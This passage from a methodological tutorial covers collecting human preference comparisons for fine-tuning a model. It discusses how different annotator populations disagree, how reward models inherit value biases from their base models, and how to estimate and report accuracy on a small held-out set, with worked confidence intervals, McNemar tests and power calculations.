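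Other results also show that adapting a model to known people doesn't carry over well to new ones. *PerSPL* (2026) reports that an extra training step improved accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for users in the training data, but by only 0.0 to 0.6 points for new users. Even a person's own writing may add little to accuracy. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) gave a model some of a Reddit user's past comments and asked it to predict that user's verdict on a new dispute. The best version was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while about 70 per cent of all verdicts were "not the asshole".

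### How much populations differ

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities. This produced 27,375 ratings rather than pairwise comparisons.

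The table lists the statistically significant differences. The paper reports them as percentages from a type of regression in which such figures usually describe odds. The last column is based on the assumption that they do here, and shows what percentage of the first group would rate a reply above a given point on the scale if 50 per cent of the second group did.

| Groups compared | Quality | Reported difference | Equivalent to 50% |
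|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | +27.9% | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | −40.6% | 37% |

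The largest differences are therefore about 11 to 13 points. The other 13 combinations of a quality with gender, age, politics or ethnicity showed no significant effect. The regression also included country, which the researchers don't list as a significant predictor. Differences within groups were large. Agreement about toxicity among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

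Shifts of this size matter most for close questions. If 80 per cent of one population prefers the alarm, a 13-point drop leaves the majority label unchanged, but if 55 per cent prefers the sensor, a 6-point drop reverses it. Two populations could therefore agree on nearly all of the invented team's easy comparisons and disagree on many of those about safety and privacy.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The advantage was 4.7 points for White participants' ratings over Black participants' and 3.4 points for women's over men's. Another language model did the scoring, so these differences partly reflect how that model rates toxicity and emotional awareness. Technical choices had larger effects. For example,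 keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave opinion questions to seven published reward models and converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages to compare with people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with all respondents in the PRISM dataset ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Agreement varied more between models than between demographic groups.

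The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On US opinion surveys, the models tended to be closest to people from the South with less formal education. The average rank correlation between models, which is 1 if the order is identical, was 0.67 overall. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.3 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. Telling the models to answer as a particular group didn't remove the biases.

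The overall scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the gaps between a model's scores as well as their order. The ranking of groups within one model is less affected by this problem.

### Values that no worker supplied

A fine-tuned model's judgements also depend on its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, start from two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

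The researchers found the same pattern across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, and Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships. The difference was medium by the usual standards of psychology (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and was already present in the pretrained models.

They then trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In a further experiment with Qwen, a third family of models, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons.

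That is over 300 times the invented team's training set, but the two datasets are not fully comparable. Christian and colleagues used general chatbot data, and presumably few of their comparisons were about freedom or love. Far fewer comparisons can be enough when they target one value, just as a few dozen statements about each value were enough for Nie and colleagues. The team's 320 comparisons might therefore shift the model's judgements about safety and privacy without changing the views on friendship or ambition that it learned in pretraining.

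The team can check for this by fine-tuning two base models from different families on the same comparisons. If the two models then disagree about some new outcomes, the workers' answers don't determine those judgements.

### Holding out workers, caps and quotas

A worker-disjoint split takes planning. Suppose the team assigned workers to comparisons at random and then decided to hold out eight of the 40. The chance that all three judgements on a comparison come from those eight is 0.6 per cent, so only about two of the 400 comparisons would have labels from held-out workers alone. About 200 would have labels from the other 32 alone, and the rest, nearly half the data, would have labels from both groups.

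The team could have set up a proper test on new workers from the start, with each worker still giving 30 judgements. They could have divided the 40 workers into five groups of eight and the 100 contexts into five groups of 20, and given each group of workers one group of contexts. They could then have trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once, as OpenAI did. If accuracy had fallen, however, the team couldn't have told how much of the fall came from the new workers and how much from the new contexts.

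A team that has already collected its data can ask new workers about the same 80 held-out comparisons. Three judgements on each would cost $30. Since the comparisons are identical, any systematic difference between the two sets of labels comes from the workers. Recruiting 48 new workers for five judgements each is better than recruiting eight for 30 each, because eight people are a poor sample of a platform's workers.

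The simplest protection against very active workers is a cap on how many judgements each one can submit. With a cap of 45, 1,200 judgements need at least 27 workers. A cap slows collection slightly, and somebody with two accounts can get round it.

Removing workers who seem odd is a worse solution. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme in a dataset about harm. Most people were more consistent than chance, but bad annotators did not form a separate cluster. Any cut-off is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and a strict one may remove people with unusual views as well as careless ones.

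Quotas fix the number of workers from each group in advance. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balance of gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country. With 40 workers, a team can balance only one or two characteristics. Two genders, four age groups and three political leanings already make 24 combinations, leaving fewer than two workers for each on average. A quota for people over 80 also can't help if hardly any of them use the platform.

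### Reweighting the answers

If the workers' ages don't match those of the population the team cares about, the team can give some workers' answers more weight than others'. Suppose 32 of the 40 workers are under 50 and eight are older, but the team wants to represent a town where half the adults are under 50. The team asks all 40 about the sensor.

| Age | Workers | Prefer the sensor | Share of town | Weight per worker |
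|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 32 | 24 (75%) | 50% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| 50 or over | 8 | 2 (25%) | 50% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |

Without weights, 26 of the 40 (65 per cent) prefer the sensor. With weights, the share is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 25 = 50 per cent, so the sensor no longer has a majority.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because each older worker counts four times as much as a younger one. If one more older worker had preferred the sensor, the weighted share would have been 56 per cent. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 40² / (32 × 0.625² + 8 × 2.5²) = 25.6, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 26 equally weighted workers.

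Weighting also can't add the opinions of workers aged 50 or over to comparisons that none of them judged. With the normal three judgements per comparison, that would be about half of the comparisons. The team can still multiply each judgement's training loss by the worker's weight. The model then learns more from older workers on the comparisons they did judge, and may apply what it learns to the others.

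Weighting also assumes that the eight older workers resemble other people of their age in the town. People over 50 who do paid tasks online may be unusually comfortable with technology, which matters in a question about a sensor. And if age has little to do with the answers, weighting by age mostly adds noise. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that the characteristics platforms record, such as age and education, predict individual judgements poorly. Demographics may be more useful for predicting averages. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that used them to predict average ratings of conversational safety better than an earlier method did.

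### A second test set from other people

The most direct check is to put the same 80 held-out comparisons to people outside the platform whom the model's judgements will affect. For the sensor, these are old people living alone and their families, whom the team could reach through a day centre or by telephone. Each judgement will cost more than it does on the platform, but 240 judgements may be enough to reveal a large difference.

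The two sets of labels will differ even if the two populations think alike. If each majority of three is right with probability 0.896, two independent sets agree on 0.896² + 0.104² = 81 per cent of comparisons, so about 15 of the 80 labels would differ through noise alone. The new workers from the original platform provide a baseline for this noise. If their labels differ from the original ones on 15 comparisons and the old people's differ on 27, the extra 12 are a sign of a real difference between the populations.

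The team should test the base model against each set of labels too. Suppose it gets these results.

| Source of the 80 labels | Base model right | Fine-tuned model right |
|---|---|---|
| Original 40 workers | 56 | 64 |
| New workers, same platform | 55 | 62 |
| Old people living alone | 57 | 56 |

The seven-point gain among new workers suggests that the model has learned something the platform's workers share, but the training did not help with old people living alone. If the team had measured only the fine-tuned model's accuracy, it would have seen a drop from 64 to 56 and might have concluded that the training worked less well for old people, rather than not at all.

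### Naming the group

Training a model on one group's values is fine if the team says which group. A hospital may want a model that judges as its nurses do, and a housing association may want one that judges as its tenants do. Every dataset reflects somebody's views, and naming the group lets others test whether the model matches it, for example by recruiting more nurses and comparing their judgements with the model's. Ouyang and colleagues took this position on InstructGPT, saying that it followed the preferences of "a specific group of people" (mainly their labellers and researchers) rather than human values in any broader sense.

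They list other influences besides the labellers. The researchers wrote the instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Those customers came largely from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. In the invented project, the staff who chose the 100 contexts likewise decided which values the workers could express.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that "alignment" with human values is a phrase nearly everyone can support because it doesn't specify whose values. They ask dataset makers to say whether they want to impose one definition or record many people's beliefs. The invented team mixes the two approaches by asking workers for their own opinions and then discarding the minority's.

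The views of 40 people from one platform are weak evidence about humanity when a comparison is contested. Many of the comparisons may have answers that almost everyone shares, such as wanting an alarm in a fire, and that is a possible defence of the phrase "human values". Data from a second population can show which comparisons these are. But a base model probably gets most of them right already, and the comparisons on which fine-tuning changes its answers are more likely to be contested.

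The named group may still be the wrong one for some uses. A model that judges as nurses do also affects patients, who didn't choose the nurses to speak for them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the preferences of a minority might deserve extra weight when a model's output mainly affects that minority. For the sensor, that would mean giving old people who live alone more weight than their share of the population. The team would have to make this moral choice itself, because demographic data can't settle it.

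## Reading an accuracy from a small held-out set

The fine-tuned model got 64 of the 80 held-out comparisons right, or 80 per cent. If the team had written a different set of 20 test contexts, the count might have been 60 or 67. The model's true accuracy is the share it would get right among all the comparisons that the same staff and workers might have produced, and readers need to know how far the 80 per cent could be from it.

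In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its publication AI 800-3 in *New Report*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The invented model gives each outcome a fixed value score, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent, with no sampling error. Anyone who plans to use the model cares about generalized accuracy, which 80 comparisons can only estimate.

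### From 64 out of 80 to an interval

Score each comparison 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true accuracy is p, the score is 1 − p above its average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the average of n scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

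√(0.8 × 0.2 / 80) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

The normal approximation assumes the estimate follows a bell curve and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 71.2 to 88.8 per cent. But it calculates the standard error at the observed accuracy of 80 per cent. If the true accuracy were 70 per cent, the standard error would be 5.1 points, so a score of 64 would be less surprising than the approximation implies.

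The Wilson interval corrects this. It keeps every value of p for which the observed accuracy p̂ is within 1.96 of p's own standard errors. Solving for the ends, with z = 1.96, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.824 ± 0.091) / 1.048,

or 70.0 to 87.3 per cent. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Method | 95% interval for 64 of 80 | Width |
|---|---|---|
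| Normal approximation | 71.2% to 88.8% | 17.5 points |
| Wilson | 70.0% to 87.3% | 17.3 points |
| Clopper-Pearson ("exact") | 69.6% to 88.1% | 18.6 points |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.9% to 87.3% | 17.4 points |

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every accuracy that would give a model at least a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring 64 or higher and at least a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring 64 or lower. This guarantees that at least 95 per cent of such intervals contain the true accuracy, but the share is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every accuracy between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. After 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, the probabilities follow a Beta(65, 17) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95 per cent of that distribution.

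Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with true accuracies drawn evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. At 100 items, the normal approximation's 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the items, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95 per cent even in small tests. The normal approximation is worst when accuracy is near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model got all 80 comparisons right, the normal approximation would give an interval of zero width at 100 per cent, while Wilson's would run from 95.4 to 100 per cent.

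A few months earlier, Miller (2024) had recommended the normal approximation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He also advised evaluators to report the number of questions, print the standard error beneath every score, correct for related questions, compare two models question by question, and work out in advance what size of difference a test could detect. His advice assumes many questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new tests, so he disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than it seems. For 64 out of 80, the normal and Wilson intervals are almost equally wide and differ by little more than a point at each end. The team's other choices will matter far more, but it should use Wilson's interval because doing so takes no extra effort.

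Official guidance from 2026 recommends reporting some measure of uncertainty but doesn't require a particular method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until the end of March. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government bodies in ten jurisdictions including the UK, the US and the EU, accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals. It also recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items, and calls tuning on the data used for final results one of the "most common and consequential mistakes". It covers automated tests of what models can do, so it applies to value judgements only by analogy.

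### Four comparisons from one context

The intervals so far assume that the 80 comparisons are independent, but each context supplies four of them. If the model fails to account for a house being on fire, it will probably get several of the four wrong. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly results within a context are related. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the model always gets all four right or all four wrong. With a ρ of 0.3 and an accuracy of 80 per cent, a model that gets one comparison wrong has a 44 per cent chance of getting another in the same context wrong, instead of 20 per cent.

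For m comparisons per context, correlation multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

The 80 comparisons therefore carry as much information as 80 / 1.9 ≈ 42 independent ones. The standard error rises from 4.5 to 6.2 points, and the Wilson interval for 42 items runs from 65.7 to 89.3 per cent. The uncorrected interval would contain the true accuracy only about 84 per cent of the time.

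The correlation ρ varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for school maths problems generated from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. In the maths test, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. The 0.3 used for the invented project is a guess between these extremes.

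Extra comparisons in the same contexts add little. If the team also used the two spare pairs in each held-out context, it would have 120 comparisons, but they would provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. Adding just 12 comparisons from three new contexts would give the same benefit.

The team can also let the data show how much the contexts matter. Suppose the model got all four comparisons right in 12 contexts, three right in three contexts, two right in two, and one right in three, for a total of 64. An average context has 3.2 right answers. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends squares each context's distance from this average, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of comparisons:

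√(12 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.2² + 2 × 1.2² + 3 × 2.2²) / 80 = √25.2 / 80 ≈ 0.063.

That is 6.3 points, close to the 6.2 from the design effect. Miller found that clustering made the standard error about three times as large for one reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10 per cent larger for another.

Resampling by context does the same job without a formula. The team draws 20 contexts at random from the 20 it has, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy on all the comparisons in the drawn contexts. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. It must draw whole contexts, because drawing single comparisons would break up the groups and bring back the original error.

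Twenty contexts are only just enough for these methods. In Qiu's closest case, with 20 templates and five problems from each, the ordinary interval contained the true score 69 per cent of the time, and resampling by template raised this coverage to 93 per cent. With ten templates, resampling gave only 85 per cent coverage. With 40 programming tasks from a single repository, coverage was zero, since a test with one source contains no information about how sources differ. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent for single-attempt accuracy. The invented team could estimate ρ from its 80 training contexts by predicting each one with a model that didn't train on it.

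In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) tested clustered standard errors in simulations with 50 groups of 100 to 300 strongly correlated observations. Clustered intervals contained the true accuracy 93.6 per cent of the time, and ordinary intervals 43.5 per cent. Those groups were far larger than the invented team's groups of four, so ignoring the contexts would do the team less harm. Bowyer and colleagues are more sceptical about clustered standard errors in small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at every sample size.

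### When workers overlap too

The same worker also judged comparisons in several contexts. If one worker cares unusually strongly about privacy, she may help decide labels in several contexts that the model then gets wrong. Clustering by context misses this because it treats different contexts as independent.

Each majority label combines three workers' judgements, so it is easier to work with the 240 single judgements behind the 80 held-out comparisons. The team can record whether the model agrees with each judgement, then resample both workers and contexts, counting each worker as many times as they are drawn. Agreement with single judgements will be lower than 80 per cent, because one worker's judgement is noisier than a majority of three. It would be about 73 per cent under the earlier estimates, in which the model is 88 per cent accurate and single judgements match the majority view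 80 per cent of the time.

A mixed model handles both groupings in one calculation. *New Report* describes NIST's use of such models, which estimate a separate difficulty for each question. For the team, the probability that the model agrees with a judgement would be

σ(β + contextᵢ + comparisonⱼ + workerₖ),

where β reflects the overall level of agreement and the other three terms are random shifts that average zero. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models on three tests, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, in return for more assumptions. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses a version with only an item term, as a description of item difficulty rather than a replacement for direct tests between models.

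When 40 workers each give about six held-out judgements, the second grouping will probably widen the interval only slightly. If just two workers had given all the judgements, no calculation could show how the results would differ with other workers.

### Judging the gain from 56 to 64

The base model got 56 of the 80 comparisons right and the fine-tuned model got 64, a gain of 10 percentage points. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 80 comparisons, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 80 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 80) ≈ 6.8 points, and the 95 per cent interval would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23.

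But both models answered the same comparisons, so much of the luck in choosing them cancels out. An item that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls an item that goes from wrong to right a fix, and one that goes from right to wrong a break. The gain is the number of fixes minus the number of breaks, divided by the number of items.

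McNemar's test uses only these changed items. If fine-tuning made no difference to accuracy, each changed item would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. Suppose there were 14 fixes and 6 breaks. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 0.058, and doubling it to allow for equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.115. With 10 fixes and 2 breaks, the same calculation gives p = 0.039.

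| | 14 fixes, 6 breaks | 10 fixes, 2 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain | 8 items (10 points) | 8 items (10 points) |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.115 | p = 0.039 |
| Mid-p version | p = 0.078 | p = 0.022 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the gain | −0.8 to 20.8 points | 1.7 to 18.3 points |

Both columns describe a model that went from 56 to 64, so a report that gives only the two totals omits information readers need to judge the gain. The counts are also useful because a model that gets six questions wrong that the base model got right is changing its judgements less selectively than one that does so on two.

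Because the number of fixes must be a whole number, the exact test's true false-alarm rate is usually below the nominal 5 per cent. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend it over the exact test, as does *TRIAGE*, a review of how to report on clinical AI, for small and moderate samples. Both versions lead to the same conclusion for each column, but the team should choose between them before seeing the results.

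Results as unclear as those in the first column are common at this size. *PriorProof* (2026) compares an automatic measure of originality in mathematical proofs with a language model on 76 pairs that people had judged. Only the language model was right on 15 of the pairs, and only the measure was right on 8, which gives p = 0.210.

McNemar's test assumes that the comparisons are independent, so it has the same problem as the simple intervals when several comparisons share a context. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues for paired results that are grouped in this way. When every context has the same number of comparisons, the test statistic is the square of the total net change divided by the sum of the squared net changes for each context. Suppose the 10 fixes and 2 breaks came from only five contexts,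 with net changes of +3, +3, +2, +2 and −2. The statistic is then 8² / (9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4) ≈ 2.13, which gives p = 0.14, compared with 0.039 from McNemar's test.

That test relies on a large-sample approximation, but only five contexts changed. A safer method is to list every combination of plus and minus signs for the five net changes. Of the 32 combinations, eight have a total of at least 8 in either direction, so p = 0.25. The apparently significant gain depended on counting 12 changes as separate evidence when they came from five contexts.

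For the other version, suppose one context gained three right answers, three gained two each, five gained one each, one lost two and four lost one each. The clustered standard error of the gain is then 6.9 points rather than 5.5, and the interval runs from −4 to 24 points. These data are therefore compatible with anything from slight harm to a gain more than twice the one observed.

### How large a held-out set would settle it

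A p-value of 0.115 is weak evidence that fine-tuning did nothing, because a test this small would often miss a real improvement. Suppose the true rise is δ and fine-tuning changes whether the model is right on a share q of all items. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of independent items needed is about

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − δ²))² / δ².

If the true accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent and a quarter of the items change between right and wrong, the held-out set needs about 194 items. Miller's formula, which uses a slightly different approximation, gives 189. If only 15 per cent of items change, 116 are enough, because fewer new errors offset the corrections. The team won't know the share of items that change until it has trained a model, but can estimate it from validation comparisons.

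With 80 independent items, the chance of detecting the same rise is about 43 per cent, and somewhat lower with the exact test. The smallest rise that the team could detect 80 per cent of the time is about 15 points, or 12 items. If changes within a context have a correlation of 0.3, this minimum is about 21 points.

Correlation also raises the number of items required from 194 to 194 × 1.9 ≈ 369, or 93 contexts with four comparisons each. At the earlier prices ($10 to write a context and 12.5 cents per judgement), this test would cost about $1,070, more than the team's 80 training contexts and their judgements. Hong and colleagues give a general version of this calculation that uses a variance estimated from pilot data. In their simulations, the sample sizes calculated for 80 per cent power achieved 80.2 per cent. But they used a pilot of 2,000 groups, and a small team's variance estimate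 would be much rougher.

Low power also makes significant gains look too large. If 20 items change, the exact test gives p < 0.05 only when at least 15 are fixes and at most 5 are breaks, which is a gain of at least 12.5 points. A true gain of 10 points could then be significant only if chance had made the measured gain larger. If teams publish only significant results, the published gains from small held-out sets will tend to be inflated.

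Asking a model the same question several times doesn't add items either, but it can reduce noise if the model's written answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, averaging two answers to each question reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. Where possible, he prefers to read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly. The invented model's value scores don't vary between runs, so repeating its test wouldn't reduce noise.

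### Testing on every comparison in turn

Cross-validation makes better use of the data the team already has. It splits the 100 contexts into five groups, or folds, of 20, and a model trained on four of the folds predicts the comparisons in the fifth. Repeating this for each fold gives a held-out prediction for all 400 comparisons.

Suppose the five folds give 64, 61, 66, 59 and 65 correct out of 80 each, for a total of 315 out of 400, or 79 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, the 400 comparisons carry as much information as about 210 independent ones. The 95 per cent interval then runs from 73 to 84 per cent, which is 11 points wide, compared with 24 for the single held-out set. The effective number is also just above the 194 comparisons needed to detect a rise from 70 to 80 per cent.

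The five scores depend on each other, so a standard error calculated from their spread isn't trustworthy. Their standard deviation is 3.6 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 1.6, compared with 2.8 from the calculation by context. Any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 contexts, so the five models learned mostly from the same labels, including the same wrong ones, and will tend to make the same mistakes. Each context that tests one model also helped to train the other four. Even if the scores were independent, five would be too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

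The better calculation, by context, accounts for luck in which contexts the team tested, but not fully for luck in which contexts it trained on. In general, no formula based on one round of cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the resulting accuracy, so the team should treat the interval of 73 to 84 per cent as slightly too narrow.

Cross-validation also measures a training method rather than one finished model. The 79 per cent is the average for five models, but the team will probably use a sixth, trained on all 400 comparisons. That model might do slightly better, but it would have no test of its own. If the team uses the folds to choose settings such as the number of passes, the score will be too high. To avoid this, the team has to choose the settings separately within each set of 80 training contexts, which is called nested cross-validation.

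For a project with 100 contexts, nested cross-validation is probably worth the trouble, because low-rank fine-tuning on a few hundred comparisons takes little effort compared with writing another 80 contexts. With a single held-out set, though, outsiders can more easily check that nobody used it for anything else.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts a comparison as right whether the model gave the better outcome a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. Log loss, which is the training loss averaged over the held-out comparisons, depends on that probability. A lower log loss is better, and a model that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.69.

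Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives its preferred outcome a probability of 80 per cent, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the fine-tuned model uses only three levels of confidence.

| Probability given to its preferred outcome | Comparisons | Right | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
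| 61% | 16 | 10 (63%) | 39% to 82% |
| 81% | 24 | 17 (71%) | 51% to 85% |
| 97% | 40 | 37 (93%) | 80% to 97% |

The model's average confidence is 85 per cent and its accuracy is 80 per cent, so it looks overconfident. But each stated probability lies within its interval, though only just in the last row, so the team can't rule out good calibration. With eighty comparisons, a table like this can show only gross errors, and the 400 predictions from cross-validation would be a better basis for it.

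The log loss here is 0.47. The three mistakes made with 97 per cent confidence account for more than a quarter of it. One recorded answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 per cent would add as much to the total as ten answers at 50 per cent. Since about one label in ten may be wrong, the team should check the model's most confident mistakes before interpreting the loss. If the model is overconfident throughout, the team can divide all the score differences by one constant, chosen on validation data. This improves the log loss without changing which outcome has the higher score.

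The team also has to decide whether the probabilities should match single judgements or majority labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities are for single judgements. If 80 per cent of workers prefer the sensor, a majority of three will prefer it about 90 per cent of the time, so a model that correctly predicts 80 per cent will seem underconfident when the team tests it on majority labels. A team that cares how divided people are should calculate log loss on the vote shares instead.

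Accuracy also averages over easy and hard comparisons. If each comparison has three judgements and the earlier figure of 0.8 holds, about 42 of the 80 held-out comparisons would have unanimous labels and 38 would be split two to one.

| Labels | Base model right | Fine-tuned model right | Expected from a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous (42) | 34 | 38 | 41 |
| Split two to one (38) | 22 | 26 | 30 |

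In this example, fine-tuning helped equally with split and unanimous comparisons. The overall score would still have been 64 if all eight extra right answers had come from only one kind. If they had all come from split comparisons, the model would have moved towards the workers' views on contested questions, where the labels are least reliable. It would have corrected clear mistakes if they had all come from unanimous ones.

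Accuracy estimates from subgroups this small are imprecise. *PriorProof* divides its 76 pairs into four groups of 19 by how far apart the measure's scores were. As one would expect, agreement with people was lower where the scores were closest (63 per cent) than where they were furthest apart (84 per cent), but the Wilson intervals run from 41 to 81 per cent and from 62 to 95 per cent, respectively.

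### Writing up the result

A results paragraph for the invented project, using the version with 14 fixes and 6 breaks, could read as follows.

The model was trained on 320 comparisons from 80 contexts and tested once on 80 comparisons from 20 other contexts. Each label is the majority of three judgements. The same 40 workers judged both sets, so the result doesn't measure accuracy for new workers. The fine-tuned model matched 64 of the 80 test labels (80 per cent; 95 per cent interval 66 to 89, assuming a correlation of 0.3 within contexts), and the base model matched 56 (70 per cent). A perfect model would match about 72. Fine-tuning corrected 14 of the base model's answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 10 percentage points (95 per cent interval −4 to 24, clustered by context; exact McNemar p = 0.115, treating comparisons as independent). The fine-tuned model matched 38 of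 42 unanimous labels and 26 of 38 split ones, and its log loss was 0.47. The gain is promising but uncertain, and detecting a true gain of this size reliably would take roughly 370 test comparisons.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on 100 orthodontic questions, is a good example of reporting such limits openly. It states that its Wilson intervals ignore clustering and describe only those questions, and it compares models using the items on which they differed.

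A report on a small held-out set should include:

- the numbers of contexts, comparisons, workers and judgements per label, and whether any contexts or workers appear on both sides of the split
- the number right, with an interval that allows for clustering by context
- the base model's score on the same items, with fixes and breaks counted separately
- how many configurations and random seeds the team tried, and whether the held-out set influenced any choice
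- the score of a context-blind baseline
- the estimated noise ceiling
- log loss, and accuracy on unanimous and split labels
- a file with each item's context, anonymous worker codes and judgements, and both models' probabilities, so that others can redo the calculations
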